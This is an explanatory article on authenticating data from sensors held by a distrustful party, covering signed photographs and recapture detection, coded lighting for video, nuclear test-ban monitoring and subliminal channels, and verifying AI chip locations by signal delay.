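The paper gives the iPhone's false-alarm rate as 0.02 percent. That is probably a slip, since even one false alarm in about 45 ordinary scenes is a rate of about 2 percent. A 2 percent rate is high if forgeries are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 signed photos are recaptures. The iPhone method would detect 95 of them and wrongly mark about 2,000 genuine ones. Liu and colleagues sensibly present the mark as a reason to look more closely and let the viewer decide.

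The phones' depth sensors had a range of about eight metres. Beyond that distance, a screen would have to be about 11 metres wide to fill the view of an ordinary phone camera, which Liu and colleagues consider too expensive for most forgers. With five-times zoom, though, the screen would need to be little more than two metres wide, the width of a large television. A life-size three-dimensional model could also defeat the check, because its depth would match its appearance. A forged contract could defeat it too, because real contracts are also flat.

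### Sony's depth measurement

Sony's cameras record depth along the same optical axis as the picture, so both cover the same view. Digital Camera World links the depth data to the data the cameras use for autofocus. Autofocus typically compares the images formed by light passing through opposite sides of the lens. An object in focus appears at the same place in both images, while a nearer or farther one appears shifted.

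A rough optical calculation suggests that such a measurement works less well at long distances. With a 50 mm lens at f/2 focused at two metres, an object at three metres would shift by about 20 pixels, but with the focus at 50 metres, an object at 75 metres would shift by less than one pixel. A real mountain range may therefore look as flat as a television screen, unless the check also uses the distance at which the lens was focused. Sony publishes no error rates, so a news desk cannot tell how often the check fails.

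Depth data provides an independent check against a forger who puts a screen in front of the camera, but someone who takes over the camera may be able to forge the depth and the picture together. Only users of Sony's paid verification service can run the check, and Sony notes that some of its cameras do not support 3D detection.

Apple's phones could in principle make a similar comparison, since the iPhone in the *Scoop* tests supplied the better depth map. But Gregory points out that Apple's technical description does not mention any check for photographs of screens.

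### A code in the lighting

Researchers at Cornell University put the protection in the scene's lighting, so it works with any video camera. In *Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) make a lamp flicker in a secret random pattern too faint for people to notice. The brightness of everything the lamp lights must follow this pattern, just as readings in an industrial plant must follow a probe signal.

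In simplified form, a pixel's brightness at time t is

y(t) = b + s (1 + a c(t)) + n(t).

Here, s is the light that reaches the pixel from the coded lamp, b is the light from other sources, a is the strength of the flicker, and n is noise. The code c(t) switches randomly between +1 and −1. Someone who knows the code multiplies the pixel's value in each frame by the code and averages the results. The steady light cancels out, and a × s remains. Repeating this for every pixel gives a dim picture of the scene as lit by that lamp alone. A person pasted into the video leaves a dark hole in this picture, and cutting or rearranging the video breaks the order of the code.

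For example, if s is 100 brightness levels, a is 1 percent and the noise is two levels, the code contributes one level, half as much as the noise in a single frame. After 36 frames, just over a second of ordinary video, the average is accurate to a third of a level, and the code stands out clearly.

The Cornell group tested the method against cuts, speed changes, composites and deepfakes. It worked with moving cameras, video compression and different skin tones, and in some outdoor settings. The researchers also used up to three lamps with separate codes in one scene, so a forger would need to produce a consistent result for each.

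The method suits a press conference or a courtroom, where an organizer controls the lights. It cannot authenticate a single still picture, because the code only appears over time. Strong daylight also weakens the code. Keeping the code secret is a harder problem, because every honest recording contains the flicker. A forger might recover the code from one and try to light a false figure to match. That takes more work than an ordinary deepfake, but better generators could make it easier. A recording of a lookalike speaking under the coded lamps would pass without the forger having to recover or imitate the code.

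### When a decision depends on the picture

When a newspaper trusts its own photographer, the likely forger is someone who alters the picture later, and an ordinary C2PA signature protects well against that. In a remote identity check, the forger may be the person sending the picture, who owns the phone. The Nikon and Pixel failures matter most in such cases, because a forger needed only to have the camera in hand to exploit them.

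A signed selfie also doesn't prove that the face belonged to a living person in front of the camera. Liu and colleagues recall that early face-recognition systems accepted printed photographs. One remedy is to ask the user to make randomly chosen movements. An old recording can't respond to the request, but a deepfake generated live on a screen might, so a depth check is still useful. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers have questioned whether identity verification is the right use for Apple's system.

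In a safety inspection, an engineer might approve a repair from a photograph of a pressure gauge. The depth check helps little there because the dial is nearly flat. The engineer could ask for a video that starts with a wide view of the pipework, or compare the reading with a sensor elsewhere on the pipe. Even a genuine photograph may show the wrong gauge. Sony says its own reports do not verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

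### Privacy and unsigned pictures

A signature can endanger the photographer, because if a camera signs everything with one key, anyone who links one picture to its owner can link all the others. Google avoids this with one-time keys. Apple signs every finished picture with the same company signature, so outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from one phone. Apple can still revoke one photo or all photos from a given sensor, according to passages quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). The developers InfoQ cites object that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Gregory, who has worked on tools for human-rights witnesses for more than a decade, nevertheless counts the anonymity among the design's strengths.

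Signatures are also easy to lose. Many websites delete attached data when they resize a picture, and a forger can delete a manifest that records an AI edit. C2PA allows an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest, but this helps only if the watermark survives and someone looks for it.

A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of forgery at present. If 1 percent of honest pictures reach viewers with a signature and forgeries never do, a missing signature multiplies the odds of forgery by only 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01. If 90 percent of honest pictures had one, the factor would be 10. Security Affairs' *Google Pixel 10 adds C2PA to camera and Photos* quotes Google's aim of dividing media into items with verifiable proof of how they were made and items without it. As signing becomes more common, more suspicion will fall on honest people whose cameras cannot sign.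 Some will have old phones, and others may live where the function is unavailable. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports that Apple launched its system with restrictions in China and the European Union.

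## Nuclear test monitoring: trusting instruments on another state's soil

States that want to verify a ban on nuclear tests have to place some of their instruments inside the country they are monitoring. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) puts the necessary distance between seismic stations at 100 to 1,000 km, so monitoring a country as large as the Soviet Union required stations within its borders. The host state controls the site and could replace the recording of an explosion with one of a quiet day.

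The host has to worry too, because a rival's sealed box that sends coded messages home might report on troop movements as well as earthquakes. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years on this conflict. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, calls the two parties the host and the monitor and presumes that both will cheat if they can.

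### Messages the host can read

Encrypting the readings would stop the host from forging them, but it would also stop the host from checking what the instruments send. Sandia therefore looked for a way to authenticate the readings without keeping them secret, so that the host could read all of them but not forge them.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the example of an instrument that appends 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits together. The monitor decrypts the result and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. A forger without the key can do no better than guess, and each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being accepted.

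The host also has to decrypt each message to see what it contains. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, a host who has it in advance can forge messages. The monitor therefore hands over each key only after the message has arrived, much as Galileo publishes its keys after the tags. Until then, the host has to trust that the message contains only what the two sides agreed. If encryption and decryption use separate keys, the host can hold the decryption key from the start and read each message before passing it on, but cannot forge one.

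Sandia built the National Seismic Station, an unattended observatory, in 1978. The station sent its readings unencrypted, with a message authentication code for each one-second block, and the host could use the readings at once.

Because the monitor shares the secret key, such a code cannot prove to the United Nations that the host carried out a forbidden test. A digital signature helps only if nobody has a copy of the private key, and a state caught cheating could publish its own key and then blame forgers. Simmons's final design links two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different party. For example, the host, the monitor and a neutral state could each put a signing unit into the instrument, with a reading accepted only if it has all three signatures. All three would then have to conspire to forge a reading, and the host would gain nothing by leaking its key because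 the other two signatures would still protect the reading.

Simmons considered this a complete solution, but he assumed that a working sensor exists and that anyone who cheats will do so by manipulating its data.

### Messages hidden in the signature

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts a plan the United States considered in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a sealed unit in each silo would have reported "missile" or "no missile" through a cryptographic module designed by the Soviets. Simmons realised that the module could hide extra information in its replies. Ten bits can identify any one of 1,000 silos, so the Soviets could have learned where to aim from even a tiny leak. The United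 States never used the scheme, reportedly because of its cost. ScienceBlogs also notes that a reader doubted the missiles were Minutemen.

Simmons called such a leak a subliminal channel. In the simplest version, the instrument has two encryption keys, and messages encrypted with either one decrypt to the same reading. The host sees a correct reading, while the monitor learns one extra bit from which key the instrument used.

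Many digital signatures can carry far more because they contain a random number. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer has a secret key u and publishes a prime p, a base ω and the number k = ω^u mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r and computes

x = ω^r mod p, and then y such that m = ux + ry mod (p − 1).

The signature is the pair (x, y). Anyone can check it with the public numbers by confirming that ω^m and k^x · x^y leave the same remainder. But a monitor who knows u can also solve the second equation for r. If r is a secret message instead of a random number, the monitor can read it.

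As a small example, let p = 23, ω = 5 and u = 7, so k = 17. The instrument signs the reading 12 and hides the number 9, which gives the signature (11, 5). The host finds that 5^12 and 17^11 × 11^5 both leave a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, so the signature is valid. The monitor solves 12 = 7 × 11 + 5r mod 22 and gets r = 9.

According to Simmons, by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits in each signature. A station that signed every one-second block of data could leak about two megabytes a day, enough for a detailed log of the traffic on a nearby road.

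One remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, such as the basic form of RSA, so the instrument cannot hide information in its choice of signature. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposes another, in which the host sits between the instrument and the monitor and mixes its own random numbers into their exchange. This scrambles any hidden message but leaves the proof of authenticity valid. It requires a series of questions and answers for every message. Desmedt also notes that an instrument could still leak information through small variations in timing, which need a separate remedy.

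### Protecting the key underground

Sandia began working on tamper detection for unattended seismic stations in the 1960s, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s FACT Site*. In the National Seismic Station, the circuits that held the keys sat at the bottom of a borehole, close to the seismometers. The assembly destroyed the keys if someone tried to pull it up. A shield kept anyone from probing for the keys with radiation, and the station changed its key at regular intervals, storing enough keys for several years. A sensitive seismometer also partly protects itself, because it registers anyone who drills towards it.

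The host can still manipulate the ground motion that the seismometer measures, either by running heavy machinery nearby to drown out a weak signal or by setting off the explosion in a large cavity, which muffles the waves. The signature on the data would be valid in both cases. *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat* (Hafemeister, 2007) cites a US National Academy of Sciences panel that examined muffling in 2002 and concluded that nobody could confidently hide an explosion of more than 1 to 2 kilotons this way. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.) Detecting smaller muffled explosions depends on having sensitive stations close enough.

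### The test-ban treaty's network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System, and every member state can get the data. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its state at the end of 2025:

| Type of station | What it measures | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
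| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent on request | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Air-pressure waves too low to hear | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |
| Total | | 293 | 321 |

Sixteen laboratories support the radionuclide stations. Few hydroacoustic stations are needed because a layer of water about a kilometre down carries sound across whole oceans. According to Auer and Prior's *A new era of nuclear test verification* (2014), one hydrophone station can cover an ocean basin.

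Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, wrote for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN, 2026) that the system can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT. The National Academy panel expected the completed network to detect explosions of 100 tonnes in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America.

The network solves part of the host problem without cryptography, because seismic waves cross borders and 89 countries host the stations. To hide a large test, a state would have to falsify readings at dozens of stations that its rivals operate. Under the majority limit, most of the relevant sensors must be out of the adversary's reach, and the stations' spread across countries meets that condition for large tests. The protection is weaker for small explosions, which may register at only a few nearby stations, some of them on the tester's own soil.

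Signatures matter most at those stations. Draelos (1996), in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures because many states must be able to verify the data, and advised using them at all critical stations. By 1999 the CTBTO required authentication before certifying a station, according to *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*. That paper describes a radionuclide station that signed its e-mailed measurements and checked that the commands it received came from the data centre.

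A signature protects data only from the point where the station applies it. Hart and Rembold, in *Evaluation of the Geotech SMART24BH 20Vpp/5Vpp data acquisition system*, tested a digitizer that signs data inside the borehole. At the auxiliary seismic stations, which the host states maintain, the CTBTO pays for an interface computer that authenticates the data and sends them on, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). If such a station signs only at that computer, a host could still alter the readings on the cable from the sensor.

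The stations send their data to Vienna over a closed network. Many scientific seismometers outside the treaty system have much weaker protection. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reports that a team at the National Observatory of Athens could interrupt and falsify data from networked instruments. Analysts often use such stations to supplement the official ones, so they have to consider the risk of tampering when they weigh the data.

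### What the North Korean tests showed

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Auer and Prior give details of the first three:

| Date | Magnitude | Seismic stations that detected it | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | Found in Canada and South Korea |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 59 | None found |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 94 | Found in Japan and Russia after seven to eight weeks |

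Seismic stations establish when and where the ground shook. The calculation is like satellite navigation in reverse, using many receivers at known positions to locate one source whose position and time are unknown. More stations make the estimate more precise. The area in which a test could have taken place shrank from 800 square kilometres for the early tests to about 100, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025).

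Analysts estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of its seismic waves. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock at the Nevada test site produces a magnitude of about 4, but the relation varies with the geology. Hafemeister puts the 2006 test at 0.6 kilotons.

Analysts can also use the waves to tell whether the source was an explosion. An explosion pushes the rock outward and mainly produces pressure (P) waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other and produce strong sideways (S) waves. The ratio of P to S waves clearly identified the 2006 event as an explosion. Depth also helps distinguish earthquakes from tests, since nobody can dig a test shaft 10 km deep. In October 2024, when the network detected two small events in northern Iran, analysts used methods like these to confirm that they were natural.

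None of this distinguishes a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, which someone could produce, at great expense, by stacking 600 tonnes of explosives in a tunnel. The network relies on radioactive gas for proof. Splitting uranium or plutonium produces several radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing and can seep through cracks in the rock.

Xenon isotopes decay at different rates, so their proportions can be used to estimate the age of the gas. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.25 days, and xenon-131m has a half-life of 11.8 days. After 50 days, about 0.14 percent of the first and 5 percent of the second remain, so their ratio has changed almost fortyfold, ignoring any xenon that forms later as other elements decay. In April 2013, stations at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia measured a ratio consistent with an explosion on the date of North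 Korea's February test.

Nuclear power plants and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon. Fresh samples are easier to attribute because explosions produce a higher share of short-lived xenon isotopes than reactors do. After seven weeks those isotopes have decayed, and analysts have to compare the sample with the usual background and trace the wind backwards.

No one detected radioactive gas from North Korea's 2009 test. Seismic waves pointed to an explosion and North Korea announced a nuclear test, but no radioactive sample confirmed it. Rock can trap the gas, and wind can carry it away from detectors, so missing xenon is weak evidence that an explosion was chemical. Inspectors on the ground could have looked for argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days. But the treaty permits inspections only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Eight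 of them have never ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

The CTBTO has nevertheless been preparing for inspections, and chose Namibia to host a full-scale exercise planned for 2026, its first since 2014. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin suggest that inspectors' tablets use fast shared-key codes for bulk data and digital signatures for critical evidence. This division makes sense as long as nobody later disputes the bulk data.

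In January 2026, the current pause in nuclear testing became the longest since 1945, according to the CTBTO. The organization's monitoring network is still growing slowly. In 2025 it certified an infrasound station in China and installed five newer gas detectors. The organization warns in its annual report that some equipment has outlived its useful life, while member states have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027.

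### When a station goes silent

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Within days, radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, followed by those at Bilibino and Zalesovo. Their measurements might have helped other states work out what kind of device had exploded. The operators reported communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that the accident had nothing to do with the CTBTO's work and that supplying data was voluntary. The stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo later resumed and began sending their stored data.

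Signatures could not have prevented this, because they let the monitor detect altered readings but cannot force a host to deliver data. If each block's signature covers a sequence number and a timestamp, the monitor can at least tell exactly which blocks are missing. Blocks that arrive late can still be verified if the station signed them when it made the measurement.

A station's silence is stronger evidence of concealment when stations rarely fail by accident. In 2024, the stations that collect radioactive particles delivered on average 95.5 percent of their data, and the auxiliary seismic stations delivered 84.1 percent. If a host that hides something always cuts the link, the silence of one particle station multiplies the odds of concealment by about 22, compared with about 6 for an auxiliary seismic station. Good maintenance therefore makes it harder for a host to pass off a deliberate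 cutoff as a breakdown. Authentication equipment can itself cause breakdowns, and Hafemeister lists it among the main causes of faults at the network's stations in 2006.

If their faults were independent, four particle stations chosen in advance would all be down at the same moment about four times in a million. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation for August 2019, but the stations may have had a common technical fault, since one broken network connection could cut off data from several stations in the same country.

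Overlapping coverage is the most practical protection. Xenon from the 2013 test reached one station in Russia and one in Japan, so neither country could have suppressed the finding alone. But if an accident happens deep inside a large country, the nearest foreign station may be too far away to detect anything.

Sometimes the monitor agrees that the host may withhold part of the data. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device called the Red Box, intended for monitoring nuclear warheads. It checks that data come from authentic sensors, signs the data and passes them to the host, who can review them and black out secrets before forwarding the rest. The monitor can still verify what remains. This arrangement needs rules about how much the host may remove, because otherwise the host could black out evidence of a violation.

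### One instrument for two distrustful parties

Counting warheads sharpens the conflict between host and monitor, because a detector that confirms that a container holds a real warhead could also reveal how the warhead works. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes detectors behind an "information barrier" that gives only a simple answer, such as whether the quantity of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold. The barrier protects the host's secrets, but it also hides nearly everything the monitor could use to check the answer.

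Both sides would like to be the last to examine the instrument in private. Whoever goes last could change it, so the researchers at Los Alamos propose a different procedure:

1. The two sides design the instrument together and allow no part that either of them does not fully understand.
2. The host examines several identical copies and approves them.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for use and at least one other to take home.
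4. The monitor takes the second copy apart and compares it with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen instrument together, then use it.

The random choice makes cheating risky. If the host has ten copies and the monitor dismantles one, the host does best by doctoring five. It then gets a doctored instrument into use undetected 28 percent of the time, but the monitor finds a doctored copy half the time. If the monitor dismantles three, the host does best by doctoring two. It then succeeds 13 percent of the time, and the monitor catches it 53 percent of the time. A state that expects years of inspections would probably not accept those odds.

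Several practical problems remain. Each side has to keep its copies under seal or watch. A realistic test would need several kilograms of weapons material, which only the host can supply and which the host would recognise. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the signals but would not test the detectors. MacArthur and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of what on-site tests a host could allow.

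The calculation also assumes that the monitor will recognise a doctored copy when inspecting it, but no general method guarantees this for modern electronics. A chip can contain billions of transistors, and a few extra ones could make it produce false output only after receiving a particular signal. If that signal is a 64-bit pattern, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Dismantling a chip and photographing its layers can reveal added circuits, but this destroys the chip and is slow for large designs. The same problem would affect any meters that rival states might one day install in each other's AI data centres.

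A more modest approach is to use electronics simple enough to inspect completely. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) covers "vintage verification". The instrument is built around processors from the 1970s, which have only a few thousand transistors. Their makers could not have known that the chips would be used to measure warheads, so they had no reason to add a hidden function for that purpose. Someone could still swap an old chip for a modern imitation in the same casing, so the two sides would have to choose the chips at random and open some of them to check.

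## AI chips: proving location by signal delay

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a reseller can pass a chip on to anyone after the first sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers take computers containing the company's chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. An exporter trying to locate a chip may face an adversary who owns the chip, the building that houses it and the cables leading to it.

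Sending an inspector is expensive and can fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme to show inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having a running chip prove its identity cryptographically, which a replica cannot do. Verifiers would still need to determine the chip's location remotely.

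### Addresses and satellite positions

A computer's IP address usually reveals which country it is in. But a chip's owner can route its traffic through a machine in an approved country, so the exporter sees that machine's address instead. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a demonstration that, for less than $120, fooled a location system based on network information.

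A satellite receiver is no better than the address for proving location. Satellite signals barely penetrate a data centre full of metal racks, and the same report cites a GPS spoofer that cost about $200. Galileo signs its messages, but an owner could still relay genuine signals from somewhere else into the antenna cable.

### Timing a signed reply

The leading alternative measures how long the chip takes to answer. It uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places:

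1. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.

If the round trip takes time T, of which the chip needs at least s for signing, and signals travel at speed v, the chip is no farther away than

D = v (T − s) / 2.

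Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 1 millisecond, excluding signing time, means the chip is within 100 km of the server. The server may subtract only the shortest possible signing time, because an owner who could sign half a millisecond faster than the server assumes could keep the chip 50 km beyond the calculated limit. Each server's measurement gives a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

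Internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. IAPS gives the example of a message that travelled 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are 7,500 km apart. It also reports an average round trip of 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai. A delay that long limits the distance only to 35,600 km, which rules out nothing because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. The servers therefore have to be close to the chips and have good connections. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

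An owner with a private radio link could also beat a limit calculated for fibre, because radio waves travel faster through air, at almost 300 km per millisecond. The table shows how quickly a chip in the first city would have to answer a server in the same city to rule out the second city. The distances are IAPS's rough figures.

| Cities | Distance | Limit assuming fibre | Limit assuming light in a vacuum |
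|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.67 ms |
| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |

The stricter limit would rule out every false location claim, but it would also reject many true ones. Based on some experiments with real connections, IAPS guesses that it could reject true claims more than half the time.

### What the owner can do to the delay

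A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A prompt reply therefore proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Distance, congestion or a deliberate pause could each cause a late reply, so it doesn't show where the chip is. This means that delays measured from a server in Shanghai could never show that a chip is outside Shanghai. For export controls, the test has to show that the chip is near an approved place, and IAPS recommends treating any reply slower than a fixed limit as unverified.

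Some location software tries to be more precise by converting delays into distances using typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit of 200 km per millisecond. An owner can mislead this software by renting dark fibre, an unused cable without other people's traffic, which carries replies faster than the software expects. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Dark fibre cannot exceed the physical limit, so it threatens only methods that assume a slower speed.

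The landmark servers are another weak point. IAPS cites research in which an adversary who controlled a third of the servers shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. A server inside the restricted country would be the easiest to seize. The chip's owner would also have no reason to answer it promptly, since a prompt reply could only prove that the chip is where it should not be.

### Car keys and distance bounding

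Cryptographers developed signal-delay tests long before anyone wanted to track AI chips. Many cars unlock when they exchange radio messages with a key in the driver's pocket. If the key is in the house, two thieves can use a pair of radios to relay the messages between it and the car. The car opens because the key's answers are cryptographically genuine. Francillon, Danev and Čapkun (2011) showed that this attack worked on ten car models from eight manufacturers.

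Stefan Brands and David Chaum had published a remedy called distance bounding in 1993. The key chooses a series of secret random bits and commits to them, so that it cannot change them later. The car then sends random bits one at a time. The key immediately returns each one combined with its next secret bit, and the car times the reply. After the last round, the key reveals its secret bits and signs the whole exchange. A thief beside the car who guesses the replies has a one-in-two chance of being right each time, or about one in a million over 20 rounds.

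The timed part involves almost no computation, which matters because a key 50 metres away delays a radio reply by only a third of a microsecond. AI chips could also do the quick exchange first and sign later, so that signing speed doesn't affect the measured distance.

Signal delay is a reliable measure of distance only if the clock times the right event. In 2022, Leu and colleagues published Ghost Peak, an attack on the ultra-wideband radio chips that phones and some cars use to measure distance. With a $65 device and no secret keys, they made Apple chips 12 metres apart report a distance of zero in up to 4 percent of attempts. The receiver had registered interference as an early copy of the genuine pulse. A landmark server is less exposed to this error if it times a complete signed reply, because that reply cannot exist before the challenge reaches the chip.

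### Several devices acting together

Distance bounding assumes that only one device can give the right answers. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) shows that if a device has no secret of its own, no classical scheme can guarantee proof of its position against several cooperating devices without a further assumption, such as a limit on how much data those devices can store.

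For example, suppose two servers are 200 km apart and someone claims to have a device halfway between them. Each server sends half of a question, timed so that the halves reach the midpoint together after 0.5 ms. An honest device there would combine the halves and answer both servers, and the answers would arrive at 1 ms.

Now suppose the midpoint is empty, but the adversary has one device 50 km from each server. Each device copies the half that passes it and lets the original continue to the other device. Both have the whole question after 0.75 ms. Each answers its nearest server, and the answers arrive at exactly 1 ms. More servers do not help, because the adversary can add more devices.

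Quantum position verification is meant to prevent the copying. The servers send part of the question as photons in quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly. But Buhrman and colleagues proved in 2011 that adversaries who share enough entanglement, a quantum link prepared beforehand, can still break any such scheme. The known general attack needs impractically large amounts of entanglement, so researchers now design schemes that are secure against adversaries with a limited amount. These schemes aren't ready for data centres, because AI chips have no receivers for single photons and ordinary fibre loses about 99 percent of photons over 100 km.

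The theorem of Chandran and colleagues does not apply when the chip has a built-in secret key that exists nowhere else. Devices near the servers cannot compute the signed answer themselves, so they have to send the question to the chip and wait.

### If the key leaves the chip

Suppose that a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A relay in Kuala Lumpur can forward each challenge to it, but the detour adds at least 25 ms over fibre, which the server can detect. Without this timing check, the chip's signature would still identify it but would be equally valid from anywhere in the world. However, if the owner extracts the chip's signing key and puts it in a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, the reply arrives on time with a valid signature, and the timing gives the location of that computer instead of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements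 About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore calls protection of the key the main security issue.

Recent attacks on server processors show that this protection can fail. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. They then used forged attestations to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, which is meant to protect data on its AI chips and relied on the server's attestation. WireTap, published the same month, had extracted a key from an older generation of Intel servers at similar cost. Both attacks disproved the assumption that memory encryption would protect a key from someone with physical access to the machine.

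Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That position is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a reputable cloud company, because the company guards the building. An exporter cannot rely on that protection if its adversary owns the building.

Neither attack extracted a key from an AI chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that this may be possible with laboratory tools such as ion beams and laser microscopes, and note that Nvidia does not claim protection against advanced physical attacks. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that runs most AI.) But each chip has its own key, so someone with 10,000 smuggled chips would have to extract 10,000 keys without ruining the chips. The cost per chip therefore matters more than whether a laboratory can extract one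 key.

### Recognising a chip by its quirks

Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a fingerprint. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which parts of a GPU update a shared counter when they all try at once. The manufacturer would record each chip's results for many secret starting numbers before selling it, and a server would later request one of those results. On 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

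The fingerprinting method is promising for identifying chips but does not yet work for measuring distance. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it 1 percent faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide about 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem and say that people should try to break the method before anyone relies on it. They also have not shown that fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature.

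Alpay and Alpay (2026) combined a different fingerprint with distance measurements on rented GPUs in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. For a server with an Nvidia B200, 169 measuring points around the world returned results. One reported an impossibly short delay, probably because its registered position was wrong. Measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out 11 false locations. The round trip to the nearest point took 0.79 ms, so the server could be at most 79 km from it. An older V100 had no measuring point so close by and could be placed only to within 270 km.

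In an earlier attempt with 30 measuring points, the tightest limit was 3,168 km. The test accepted the claimed location, Sofia, but could not rule out Reykjavik.

These are useful tests on real networks, but no owner was trying to cheat. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint would expose a relay, because a substitute chip would have a different one. But for the B200, the timed reply came from an open network port on the server, and the GPU's fingerprint was measured separately. An ordinary computer near the measuring points could have answered the timed messages while the GPU computed its fingerprint elsewhere.

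### Nvidia's location software

Researchers have also built a basic prototype that uses the keys in Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Nvidia later announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, which was optional for customers at first. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software assesses location from server data and communication delays.

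On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date, list of covered models or penalty for companies that refuse. Nvidia says the signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That excludes the H100, although the prototype suggests the H100's keys could support a similar check.

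Voltgrid News also cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. This is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

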